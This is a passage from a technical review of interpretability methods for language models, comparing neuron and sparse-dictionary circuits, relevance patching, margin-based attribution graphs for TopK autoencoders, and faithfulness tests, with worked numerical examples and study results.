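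The difference matters because one neuron's output is spread over many coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, which write to a stream with 4,096 coordinates. If a neuron detects plural subjects and writes equally to every coordinate, a circuit that contains the neuron preserves its whole contribution, but a circuit of 100 output coordinates preserves only 2.4% of the contribution's squared length. Arora and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately, makes individual neurons more likely to have a definite role, an effect with no equivalent for the output coordinates.

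In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates that worked equally well. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits of SAE features were somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but changing the method removed most of that gap.

### Relevance patching

The new method, relevance patching or RelP, takes the gradient of a partly linearised copy of the model. For a neuron with activation $a$ on the original input and $a'$ on a paired one, the score is

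$$\text{RelP} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial a}.$$

Here $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the usual measure of the output, such as the preference for one verb over another, calculated with the attention patterns, normalisation factors and activation function gates held at their values on the input. Only the backward pass changes, so the model's predictions stay the same.

Llama's MLPs need one more rule because each neuron multiplies two projections of the residual stream. Its activation is $\sigma(g)\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the projections and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, then $\sigma(g)$ is about 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3. With $\sigma(g)$ held constant, activation times gradient credits $g$ and $u$ with 5.3 each, for a total of twice the neuron's activation. Over a path through ten such MLPs, this doubling would multiply the credit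 by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each multiplication, so that the shares add up to the activation.

Integrated gradients are also meant to give shares that add up, but Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for them, while RelP needs one. RelP also takes its gradient at a real input, so it avoids the noise from intermediate points. However, RelP gives a neuron no credit for changing a gate or an attention pattern. The linearised Othello MLP from He and colleagues had the same limitation.

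Another team developed the method at the same time. *RelP* (2025) compares it with attribution patching on the "Mary" task in eight models, judging both by how closely they match the effects of actually replacing activations. RelP was closer, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. But when Arora and colleagues ran a benchmark for circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as for a version of attribution patching.

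### About 100 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested their circuits on the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues, using 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 to evaluate the circuits. They ran the same test, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value. They also ran the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their average values, to check that the preference for the correct verb disappeared.

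With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. SAE circuits of this size did no better. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons, and the model has about 459,000 at each position. The findings also held without paired sentences, and in two Gemma 2 models the neurons performed nearly as well as SAEs of different widths.

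These circuits consist only of MLP neurons. The attention heads keep running during the test, so the 100 neurons don't include whatever carries the subject's number from "athlete" to the verb. The results also don't show that the neurons are easy to interpret. For one neuron that mattered at the subject, the automatic description of its positive activations is about production processes. The description of its negative activations lists French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va", which are singular. A reader who saw only the first description would probably dismiss the neuron as noise.

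The neurons are also densely connected. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the verb preference. That averages 100 incoming edges per neuron, so a tree with two branches at each node would leave out nearly all of them.

A second task shows how much work remains after the tracing. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. After the researchers excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit, the method found 257. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the direction each label implied. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name another state's capital.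 Some of the neurons therefore have clear roles, but the readable circuit contains fewer than a tenth of those the method found.

### How many neurons one neuron depends on

A task can depend on a few hundred neurons even if each of them has thousands of inputs. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, measured the inputs directly (an FFN, or feedforward network, is another name for an MLP). They split every neuron's pre-activation into contributions from upstream neurons, attention outputs and embeddings, then scored each neuron or attention output $s$ by how much its contribution varies:

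$$\text{score}(i,s) = (w_i \cdot u_s)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{c}_s).$$

Here $w_i$ holds the target neuron's input weights, $u_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes to, and $\hat{c}_s$ is the activation of $s$ divided by the normalisation factor. The score is the squared weight relevance times the variance of the upstream activation.

Unlike ERA, this score doesn't depend on whether the target is active, which helps with inhibition. Take P, Q, O and N from the running example as upstream neurons. In the 1,000 Othello positions, P is active in 110, Q in 80, O in 400 and N in none. If each has an activation of 2 whenever it is active, the scores are:

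| Upstream neuron | Weight relevance | Variance of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| O | −0.5 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| N | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

O, which ERA almost eliminated, now comes first, and N still gets zero. Squaring removes the sign, which can still be read from the dot product. However, the score ignores cancellation, so it would give high ranks to both of the opposing position routes in Anthropic's single-layer model.

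To test the ranking, Knittel and Pfister kept a fixed percentage of each neuron's upstream neurons and attention outputs, along with the embeddings, and replaced the rest with their averages. They then used the AUC to measure how well the altered pre-activation predicted whether the neuron was actually active. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen active case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. With 5% of the inputs, the AUC was above 0.9 in most layers. In the middle layers, random selection reached only about 0.7 to 0.86, even with 25% of the inputs. In three of the five models, ranking by the dot product alone worked almost as well as ranking by the full score, so the weights of those models already contained most of the useful information.

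However, 5% can still be thousands of inputs. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small takes input from 33,792 upstream neurons and 9,216 attention outputs, and 5% of these is about 2,150. Fewer matter for any one text because most neurons are inactive. Knittel and Pfister estimate that when 10% are kept and 5% of neurons are active, only 0.5% contribute meaningfully, which would be about 170 upstream neurons here. That is sparse compared with the full network but far too many for a readable tree.

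They also applied the masks to all layers at once, so that errors could build up, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Masking a random 25% of the inputs raised perplexity noticeably, while masking the 25% with the lowest relevance barely changed it. As they masked more inputs, perplexity rose faster and the method lost its advantage (see the table for where) over a simpler baseline, which keeps the inputs whose activations vary most, regardless of the target neuron.

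| Model | Layers | Parameters | Inputs still kept when the advantage narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 124 million | 5–10% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 355 million | 5–10% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 774 million | about 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1.5 billion | about 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 490 million | 15–25% |

Among the GPT-2 models, the larger ones had more inputs to choose from and needed a larger share of them. Errors build up over more layers in larger models, so this doesn't prove that their neurons have denser connections, but these results don't suggest that trees of neurons get simpler with scale. The masks also show only that the inputs kept are enough. Some may be unnecessary, and a separate ranking for each input might need fewer.

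### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Choosing between neurons and features matters less if many features are already neurons. Like a transcoder feature, a neuron has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to, so a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP could copy some of the MLP's neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this in a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few neurons' output vectors. Average cosine similarity to those vectors was 52.6% higher for the vectors a transcoder learned than for those an SAE learned from the MLP's output.

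Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were copies of neurons. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, in response to different directions in the stream, so they treated each neuron as two units. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 (0.7 in some analyses) with those of the same neuron.

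A match this close is very unlikely to be chance. In Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional stream, the nearest of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.08. But even at a similarity of 0.7, half of a vector's squared length lies in other directions, so a vector described as "in disguise" can be considerably altered.

The share of features that match depends on what one counts. These figures are for four Gemma 3 models, with the 0.6 threshold:

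| Model | Share of dictionary, two-thirds of the way through | Share of feature activations there | Share of graph nodes, early third of layers | Share of graph nodes, late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 23% | 46% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 25% | 60% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 19% | 62% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 70% |

Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary but are active so often that they account for most activations at this depth. They also make up much of the late part of attribution graphs, nearest the prediction. Other model families vary more. In Qwen 3 1.7B, only 14% of the active features in the second half of the model were neuron features under the stricter threshold.

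Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a neuron's activation predicts when its matching feature is active, using pairs in Gemma 3 4B with very similar decoder vectors but a wide range of encoder similarities. The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs fell below 0.7. Encoder similarity explains much of the difference. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher for pairs with an encoder similarity of at least 0.7, but below 0.7 for pairs with a similarity between 0.3 and 0.7. A neuron and a feature can therefore have very similar decoder vectors and still be active at quite different times.

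Even an AUC of 0.977 leaves room for error with rare features. If a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, the neuron will have a higher activation on about 230 of the other tokens than on a typical token where the feature is active. In one closely examined layer, the features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so a feature is often active in only some of the contexts where its neuron is.

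Shabalin and Piotrowski also question whether the other features describe the model at all. They compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the other features scored about 0.05. This weakens the case for tracing through the other features, though the comparison covers only small changes.

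Their evidence from retraining is more mixed. With TopK transcoders of about 262,000 features, about 20,400 features reappeared when training started from different random values, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. With a JumpReLU transcoder of the same size, about 67,000 features reappeared, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of its repeatable features must therefore represent something else, which the researchers do not explain.

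### When neurons are enough

Upstream neurons are a reasonable first choice for nodes in the later layers, especially for finding what controls a prediction on a known input. If most of the active transcoder features there are near-copies of neurons, a transcoder adds reconstruction error without changing many of the nodes. Neurons are also easiest to interpret when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which of two units a passage belonged to, given examples of each. The judge was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when it saw each unit's strongest examples, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

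Learned features have a clearer advantage in early layers and for specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for units that detect one of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security". The best transcoder feature had the phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. A tree of neurons would have to represent "social security" as a combination of units that each respond to many other things. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active in one layer, while the transcoder had dedicated "red" features that each combined two to four neurons. A tree of features is shorter and clearer here because it can have one branch labelled "red" instead of three ambiguous ones.

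Anyone with a transcoder can use both neurons and learned features as nodes. If a feature closely matches a neuron in both its encoder and decoder, the neuron can replace it, and that step of the explanation then describes part of the original model. The features without a matching neuron most need testing.

Whether neurons or learned features give a more complete account depends on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction to the MLP's output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than models built with transcoders did. But in attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, meaning more of the influence could be traced back to the input.

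A small circuit may also misrepresent how the model works. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares circuits mainly by size and task performance. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which is based on work on another kind of circuit, warns that pursuing only those two goals can produce misleading explanations.

None of these studies builds two relevance trees for the same neuron, one from upstream neurons and one from features, with the same score and number of branches. Such a test could measure how much of the pre-activation each tree explains and how well a reader can use it to predict the neuron's activity on new inputs. Othello would be a good setting for this test, but so far Singh and colleagues' trees for neurons and Zhang's for features come from different models.

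## Whether the scores predict what happens when a feature is removed

If P contributes 2 to $f$'s pre-activation, removing P should lower that pre-activation by 2. Researchers can test this with zero ablation. They run the model on an input, subtract P's activation times its decoder vector from the residual stream, and let the rest of the model recompute. They then compare the actual change in $f$'s pre-activation with the predicted change. The subtraction leaves everything else in the stream at that point unchanged, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

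In the running example with a bias of −1, suppose P and Q both have an activation of 4. The pre-activation of $f$ is $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$. Removing P leaves 1, so $f$ stays active and its activation falls by 2, as predicted. If only P is active, the predicted fall is still 2, but $f$ falls only from 1 to 0, as on the first board.

Under ReLU, this is easy to fix by adding the predicted change to the pre-activation and applying the ReLU again. Here, $1 - 2 = -1$, which becomes 0. The same calculation works for inactive features. On the board where A1 is occupied, $f$ has a pre-activation of −3 and O contributes −4, so removing O should give 1 and activate $f$. The fix requires the pre-activations of inactive features, which attribution graphs normally leave out. Under TopK, it also requires the pre-activations of all competing features.

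### Features close to the cutoff

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, ran this test on pairs of SAEs, one trained on the residual stream after some layer and the other after the next layer. Five of the pairs are public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Each of these SAEs has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active at a time (32 in the largest model). Li also tested a public ReLU pair and trained eight more TopK pairs. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li removed each active upstream feature in turn, or scaled it down to 50% or 90% of its activation.

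A TopK feature's margin is the distance its own pre-activation would have to move, with all others fixed, before the feature became active or inactive. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$th largest pre-activation at a position, the margin of feature $j$ is

$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} z_j - \max(z_{(k+1)},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is active,} \\ z_j - \max(z_{(k)},\,0) & \text{if } j \text{ is inactive.} \end{cases}$$

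Active features have positive margins and inactive ones have negative margins. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and removing an upstream feature slightly changes the pre-activations of B and C:

| Feature | Pre-activation before | Margin | Change | Pre-activation after | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0 |
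| C | 0.58 | −0.02 | +0.01 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

No pre-activation moved by more than 0.03, yet B's activation fell by 0.60 and C's rose by 0.59, because C overtook B.

Li compares two ways to predict such changes. Both start from the same estimate $\widehat{\Delta z}$, which multiplies the change in the upstream activation by the gradient of every downstream pre-activation. The standard graph adds the estimate only to the features that were already active. The margin graph adds it to every feature and then selects the top $k$ again:

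$$\hat a_{\text{standard}} = a + S\,\widehat{\Delta z}, \qquad \hat a_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}\bigl(z + \widehat{\Delta z}\bigr).$$

Here $S$ sets the entries for inactive features to zero. In the example, the standard graph predicts 0.57 for B and 0 for C, while the margin graph gets both right. The error of a prediction is

$$\frac{\lVert \widehat{\Delta a} - \Delta a \rVert}{\lVert \Delta a \rVert},$$

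where $\Delta a$ is the true change in all the downstream activations. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change at all scores 1. The standard graph scores 0.97 in the example, so it is hardly better than predicting nothing.

### Selecting the features again

Real SAEs behave much like the example. The table shows the results of removing one feature, with median errors.

| SAE pair | Removals that changed which features were active | Error, standard graph | Error, margin graph |
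|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1–2 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4–5 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3–4 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Li's own, Pythia-70M, layers 3–4 | 92% | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layers 3–4 | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

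In the public TopK pairs, 73–84% of the squared change in activations came from features that became active or inactive, and the standard graph predicts this part worst. When Li scaled a feature down to 90% instead of removing it, the set of active features changed in only 19–25% of cases, and the graph's errors were much smaller, with a median of at most 0.02. A gradient-based score can therefore be accurate for a small adjustment but badly wrong for a removal.

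Checking each feature against the old cutoff isn't enough. In the example, C's new pre-activation of 0.59 is below the old cutoff of 0.60, so this method would predict that neither B nor C is active. Li tested this method on the first Pythia-70M pair, with all three intervention sizes combined. The median error was 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. Most of the gain comes from letting the features compete again. A relevance tree built from $f$'s own inputs can't show this competition, however many branches it keeps.

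Li proves that the margin graph is exact when the model's computation between the two SAEs is linear along the path of the intervention. The graph's remaining error comes from curvature, and more gradient calculations can reduce that error. With five points along the path, integrated gradients followed by a new selection had a median error of less than 0.00001 on Li's own SAEs.

At the scale Li tested, the margin graph was slower than rerunning the next layer. For 48 interventions at one position on an A100 processor, the graph took 10.3 milliseconds and rerunning took 2.93. Li recommends rerunning when only the changed activations matter. The margin graph is more useful for finding inactive features that a removal would activate. In the public TopK pairs, 80–90% of the features it predicted would become active did so, and it predicted 82–92% of the features that became active. Ameisen and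 colleagues had suggested looking for suppressed features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Combining a feature's margin with its predicted change is a way to find them.

The margin graph's predictions get worse as more features are removed together. On Li's own SAEs, its error was 0.287 for two features and 0.458 for 16. For the first Pythia-70M pair, where 16 features are the whole active set, its error was slightly higher than the standard graph's, 0.670 against 0.631. Accurate predictions for single removals don't justify pruning a tree, because pruning discards nearly all the upstream features.

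### Why ReLU dictionaries behave differently

A ReLU feature becomes active when its pre-activation passes zero, so its activation grows smoothly from zero, whereas a TopK feature's activation jumps from zero to about the value of the cutoff. In the ReLU pair, removing an upstream feature moved at least one downstream feature across zero in 69% of cases, but those downstream features accounted for only 5% of the squared change, so ignoring them adds little error.

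JumpReLU features, which many attribution graphs use, also jump when they become active. But each has a fixed threshold, so its own pre-activation is enough to predict the jump. Li extends the definition of the margin to JumpReLU features but didn't test any JumpReLU pairs. The ReLU and TopK SAEs in the comparison came from different releases, with different training code and amounts of data. The activation rule therefore may not explain all of the difference in error, though the jump itself doesn't depend on those details.

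### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li tested whether the margin graph also gives better predictions of the model's output, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Each graph was used to predict how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change after an upstream feature was removed. To get these predictions, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations at layer 4, kept the SAE's reconstruction error at its original value, and ran the remaining layers.

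Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits with the margin graph's activations and 0.146 with the standard graph's. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, so the margin graph's activations did worse than this baseline, even though they predicted the features more accurately.

The reason lies in the reconstruction error. In the example, suppose B and C have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1. When C replaces B, the SAE's reconstruction moves by

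$$\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.59^2} \approx 0.84,$$

although the model's activation vector may have moved by only a few hundredths. The activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, so the error must have moved almost as far in the opposite direction. Li's patch kept the old error and therefore put the whole jump into the model. In the public TopK pairs, the jumps from features becoming active or inactive were typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation.

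So a change in which features are active can reflect the dictionary more than the model, which has no top-$k$ rule. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the cancellation follows from the arithmetic, and Li measured it in all the TopK pairs.

The same problem affects explanations that pass through several layers of features. Li predicted activations two layers downstream by first predicting the change in the middle SAE's features, then using only that change to predict the next step. The error was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Even with the exact feature activations at the middle layer, it was 0.996, about as bad as predicting no change. When Li instead followed the change through the residual stream without converting it into features, the error was 0.053. A relevance tree converts everything into features at every level, and its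 error nodes have no inputs, so upstream changes can't affect them. For TopK SAEs on the residual stream, a chain of individually accurate steps can therefore still give a bad prediction.

### Graphs from different training runs

If two SAEs trained on the same activations give different graphs, at least some of the difference must come from the SAEs. Li trained six pairs of SAEs that differed in their random starting values and two pairs that shared starting values but received the training data in a different order. At layer 3, only about 20% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in an SAE trained with another seed.

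The graphs might still contain the same information in different pieces. Write the graph for run A as $W_A = E_A J D_A$, where $D_A$ holds the upstream decoder vectors, $E_A$ the downstream encoder vectors, and $J$ the model's gradient between the two layers. If each of A's vectors is a combination of B's vectors, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, then

$$W_A = N E_B J D_B M = N W_B M.$$

The model's part, $J$, is the same in both graphs, so one can translate B's graph into A's without matching individual features. Li fitted combinations of up to 32 vectors and measured how much of A's graph the translation reproduced. The score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared size of A's graph.

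| Part of A's graph, and method | Different seeds | Same seed, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, each feature paired with at most one other | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph, combinations of features | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| A's active features, using all of B's features | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A's active features, using only B's active features | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Most of the connections among A's active features are therefore present in B, but many run through B's inactive features. These features tend to be just below the cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss between seeds, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

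Two relevance trees for the same computation could therefore differ because a feature ranked 32nd in one run and a similar one ranked 33rd in the other. Before claiming that a branch describes the model, researchers should check that it reappears in a new training run, possibly with its role split among several features. Li didn't compare readable trees or their labels, so it is unclear how often a person would reach a different explanation.

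### Faithfulness and completeness

Removing one feature tests one part of an explanation. To test a whole circuit, researchers usually keep its features and replace all the others with zero or their average values. Marks and colleagues score the result with

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output, $m(C)$ is its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M)$ is its value for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when everything has been replaced. This is the circuit's faithfulness. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's result, and the 86-node agreement circuit that preserved 21% of performance had a faithfulness of 0.21.

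The completeness test removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, which gives $F(M \setminus C)$. A value near 0 is good because it means that nothing outside the circuit can do what the circuit does.

In the earlier example, P and Q are both at 4 and $f$ has a bias of −1. If we remove features by setting them to zero and let $m$ be $f$'s activation, then $m(M) = 3$ and $m(\varnothing) = 0$. A circuit with only P gives an activation of 1, so its faithfulness is 1/3. Q alone, which remains when P is removed, also scores 1/3. But if $m$ records only whether $f$ is active, P alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1. The completeness test shows that this circuit is missing Q, because Q alone also scores 1.

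Missing inhibition is harder to detect. Suppose O is also active at 2, which lowers $f$'s activation from 3 to 2. A circuit containing only P and Q then has a faithfulness of 3/2, and a score above 1 is a sign that the circuit omits features that inhibit $f$. The completeness score doesn't reveal the omission, because O alone can't activate $f$ and so gets a perfect 0.

Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness score" differently, for their measure of error nodes. They didn't score the small diagrams that illustrate their findings, because those diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for "this is a math problem". A relevance tree with two branches per node will often have the same gaps, so a low faithfulness score wouldn't necessarily mean that its remaining branches are wrong.

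### Testing the edges

Faithfulness and completeness evaluate a set of features, which could be connected in many different ways. A connection can be tested by removing the upstream feature and measuring the downstream one. Ameisen and colleagues did this for pairs of features and compared the effects with their attribution graphs' influence scores, which take into account every path between the two features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores and the effects were in the same order. This is good evidence that influence scores help identify which connections matter, though they could rank the effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong.

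In their addition example, the graph correctly showed separate paths but did not fully predict the effect of changing them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, which suppressed the features further along the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning, it should have been 92.

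These experiments were also a fairly lenient test of the graphs. The researchers usually changed a group of features together, checked the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest one. They acknowledge that a graph's predictions are much more precise than what these experiments tested.

### Unreadable edges in GPT-2 Small

In a LessWrong forum post, David reports a negative result from a project that replicated Marks and colleagues' algorithm on GPT-2 Small. The project scored each SAE feature by its estimated effect on the loss, kept the features with the largest scores at each stage of the model, and calculated the edges between them. It aimed to find at least one ordinary prediction that the resulting graph could fully explain.

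The test used five prompts. For each one, David looked first at the highest-scoring feature, reasoning that if the last feature before the output doesn't explain the prediction, the features upstream of it can't either.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan | Various surnames |
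| Make America Great | Again | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello | Code |

Only the parenthesis and "question" features seemed to match the model's top prediction. David then looked at the three upstream features with the strongest edges into each of them. Each time, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both predictions, so they are poor explanations of why the model chose a parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other.

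This is a fair complaint about how little a reader learns from the edges, but it isn't evidence that the edges are wrong. The project judged the graphs by reading them and reports no faithfulness score. It also labelled features by the tokens they promote, so some of the unclear ones might have made sense if labelled by the inputs that activate them. According to the post, removing a chain of related features with an obvious meaning did have sensible effects on the output.

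David concludes that ordinary SAEs are too local and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary, citing the addition result. But the project didn't run cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts, and the addition study used a far larger model and a task with a clear right answer.

### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, provides part of the missing comparison. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and applied it to a task with a partly known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should complete the second year with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, and whose effects shift when the starting year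 changes.

Goodfire built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. It then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how strongly each selected feature promoted every possible answer, using the contribution formula with an output token in place of $f$.

Many of the features were relevant, but they didn't reproduce the known neurons. The feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even for a war that started in 1790, though it looks like "greater than" when the war starts in 1711. Another feature contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers.

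Some features did something else. For example, the sixth-ranked feature for the answer "20" promoted even years after odd starting years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general.

Goodfire counts this as a successful replication because the method found interpretable, relevant features without the task-specific experiments that the original study needed. The result is mixed as a test of whether the graph recovers the mechanism. Many narrow features together may implement the same comparison that a few neurons make, or the transcoder may get similar outputs by a different method. The heatmaps can't distinguish these possibilities because they show one feature at a time, and only its direct effect on the output.

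Choosing features from one prompt also favours those that happen to suit 1711. Goodfire suggests combining scores from several prompts, which might remove the distracting features. Goodfire doesn't report a further test, which would be to remove the selected features and check whether the model starts to predict years before the starting year, first for 1711 and then for other years. If the effect appeared only near 1711, the graph would capture only a special case of the mechanism.

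### Other reasons for a mismatch

A score can be right about the learned features and still give a wrong prediction when much of the computation lies in the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request for malware written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so the refusal can't be traced to its source. Checking how much of the influence comes from errors can identify such a case before anyone interprets the graph.

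A graph with few errors on the original input can still mispredict the effects of a change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the linearised version that their graphs describe, which matches the original exactly until someone intervenes. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer, and the sizes of the effects became much less accurate than their directions. Larger dictionaries didn't help and seemed to make the problem slightly worse. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause much of the error in size. Predictions a layer or two downstream are therefore more reliable than predictions about the final output.

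Later layers may also compensate for a removal. Suppose P contributes 2 to an output directly, and a later feature R becomes active only when P is absent, adding 1.5. Removing P then lowers the output by only 0.5, even though P contributed 2 in the original run, when R was inactive. Zhang suspected similar compensation in an Othello model, where interventions in earlier layers had almost no effect. Ameisen and colleagues note that a mechanism can matter without being necessary when several work in parallel.

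One can detect compensation by running the removal twice, once with the later components held at their original values and once with everything free to change. In this example, the first run would produce a fall of 2 and the second a fall of 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues already hold MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, apart from the intended change, to prevent knock-on effects there. Removing P and R together would confirm that R was the cause.

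The third problem is that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. In another of their examples, a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and the model answers "B", the letter next to 1945. The graph traces the answer to the "B" in the prompt but not to the fact that 1945 is correct, because that fact determined where the model attended. The researchers had to search by hand to find three features that seem to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.

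Their removal tests can't show how common this is, because the tests, like the graphs, keep attention patterns at their original values. Li's graphs don't freeze attention completely, since they include a linear estimate of how it changes. To measure the effect of attention between adjacent layers, Li recalculated the attention weights after each removal and kept the rest of the estimate linear. With features reselected in both cases, this lowered the median error from 0.121 to 0.072 on the first Pythia-70M pair, but only from 0.032 to 0.027 on the Pythia-160M pair. For longer paths, the simplest check is to repeat the removal with attention free to change. If the result differs greatly from the frozen version, the explanation also has to cover why the heads attended where they did.
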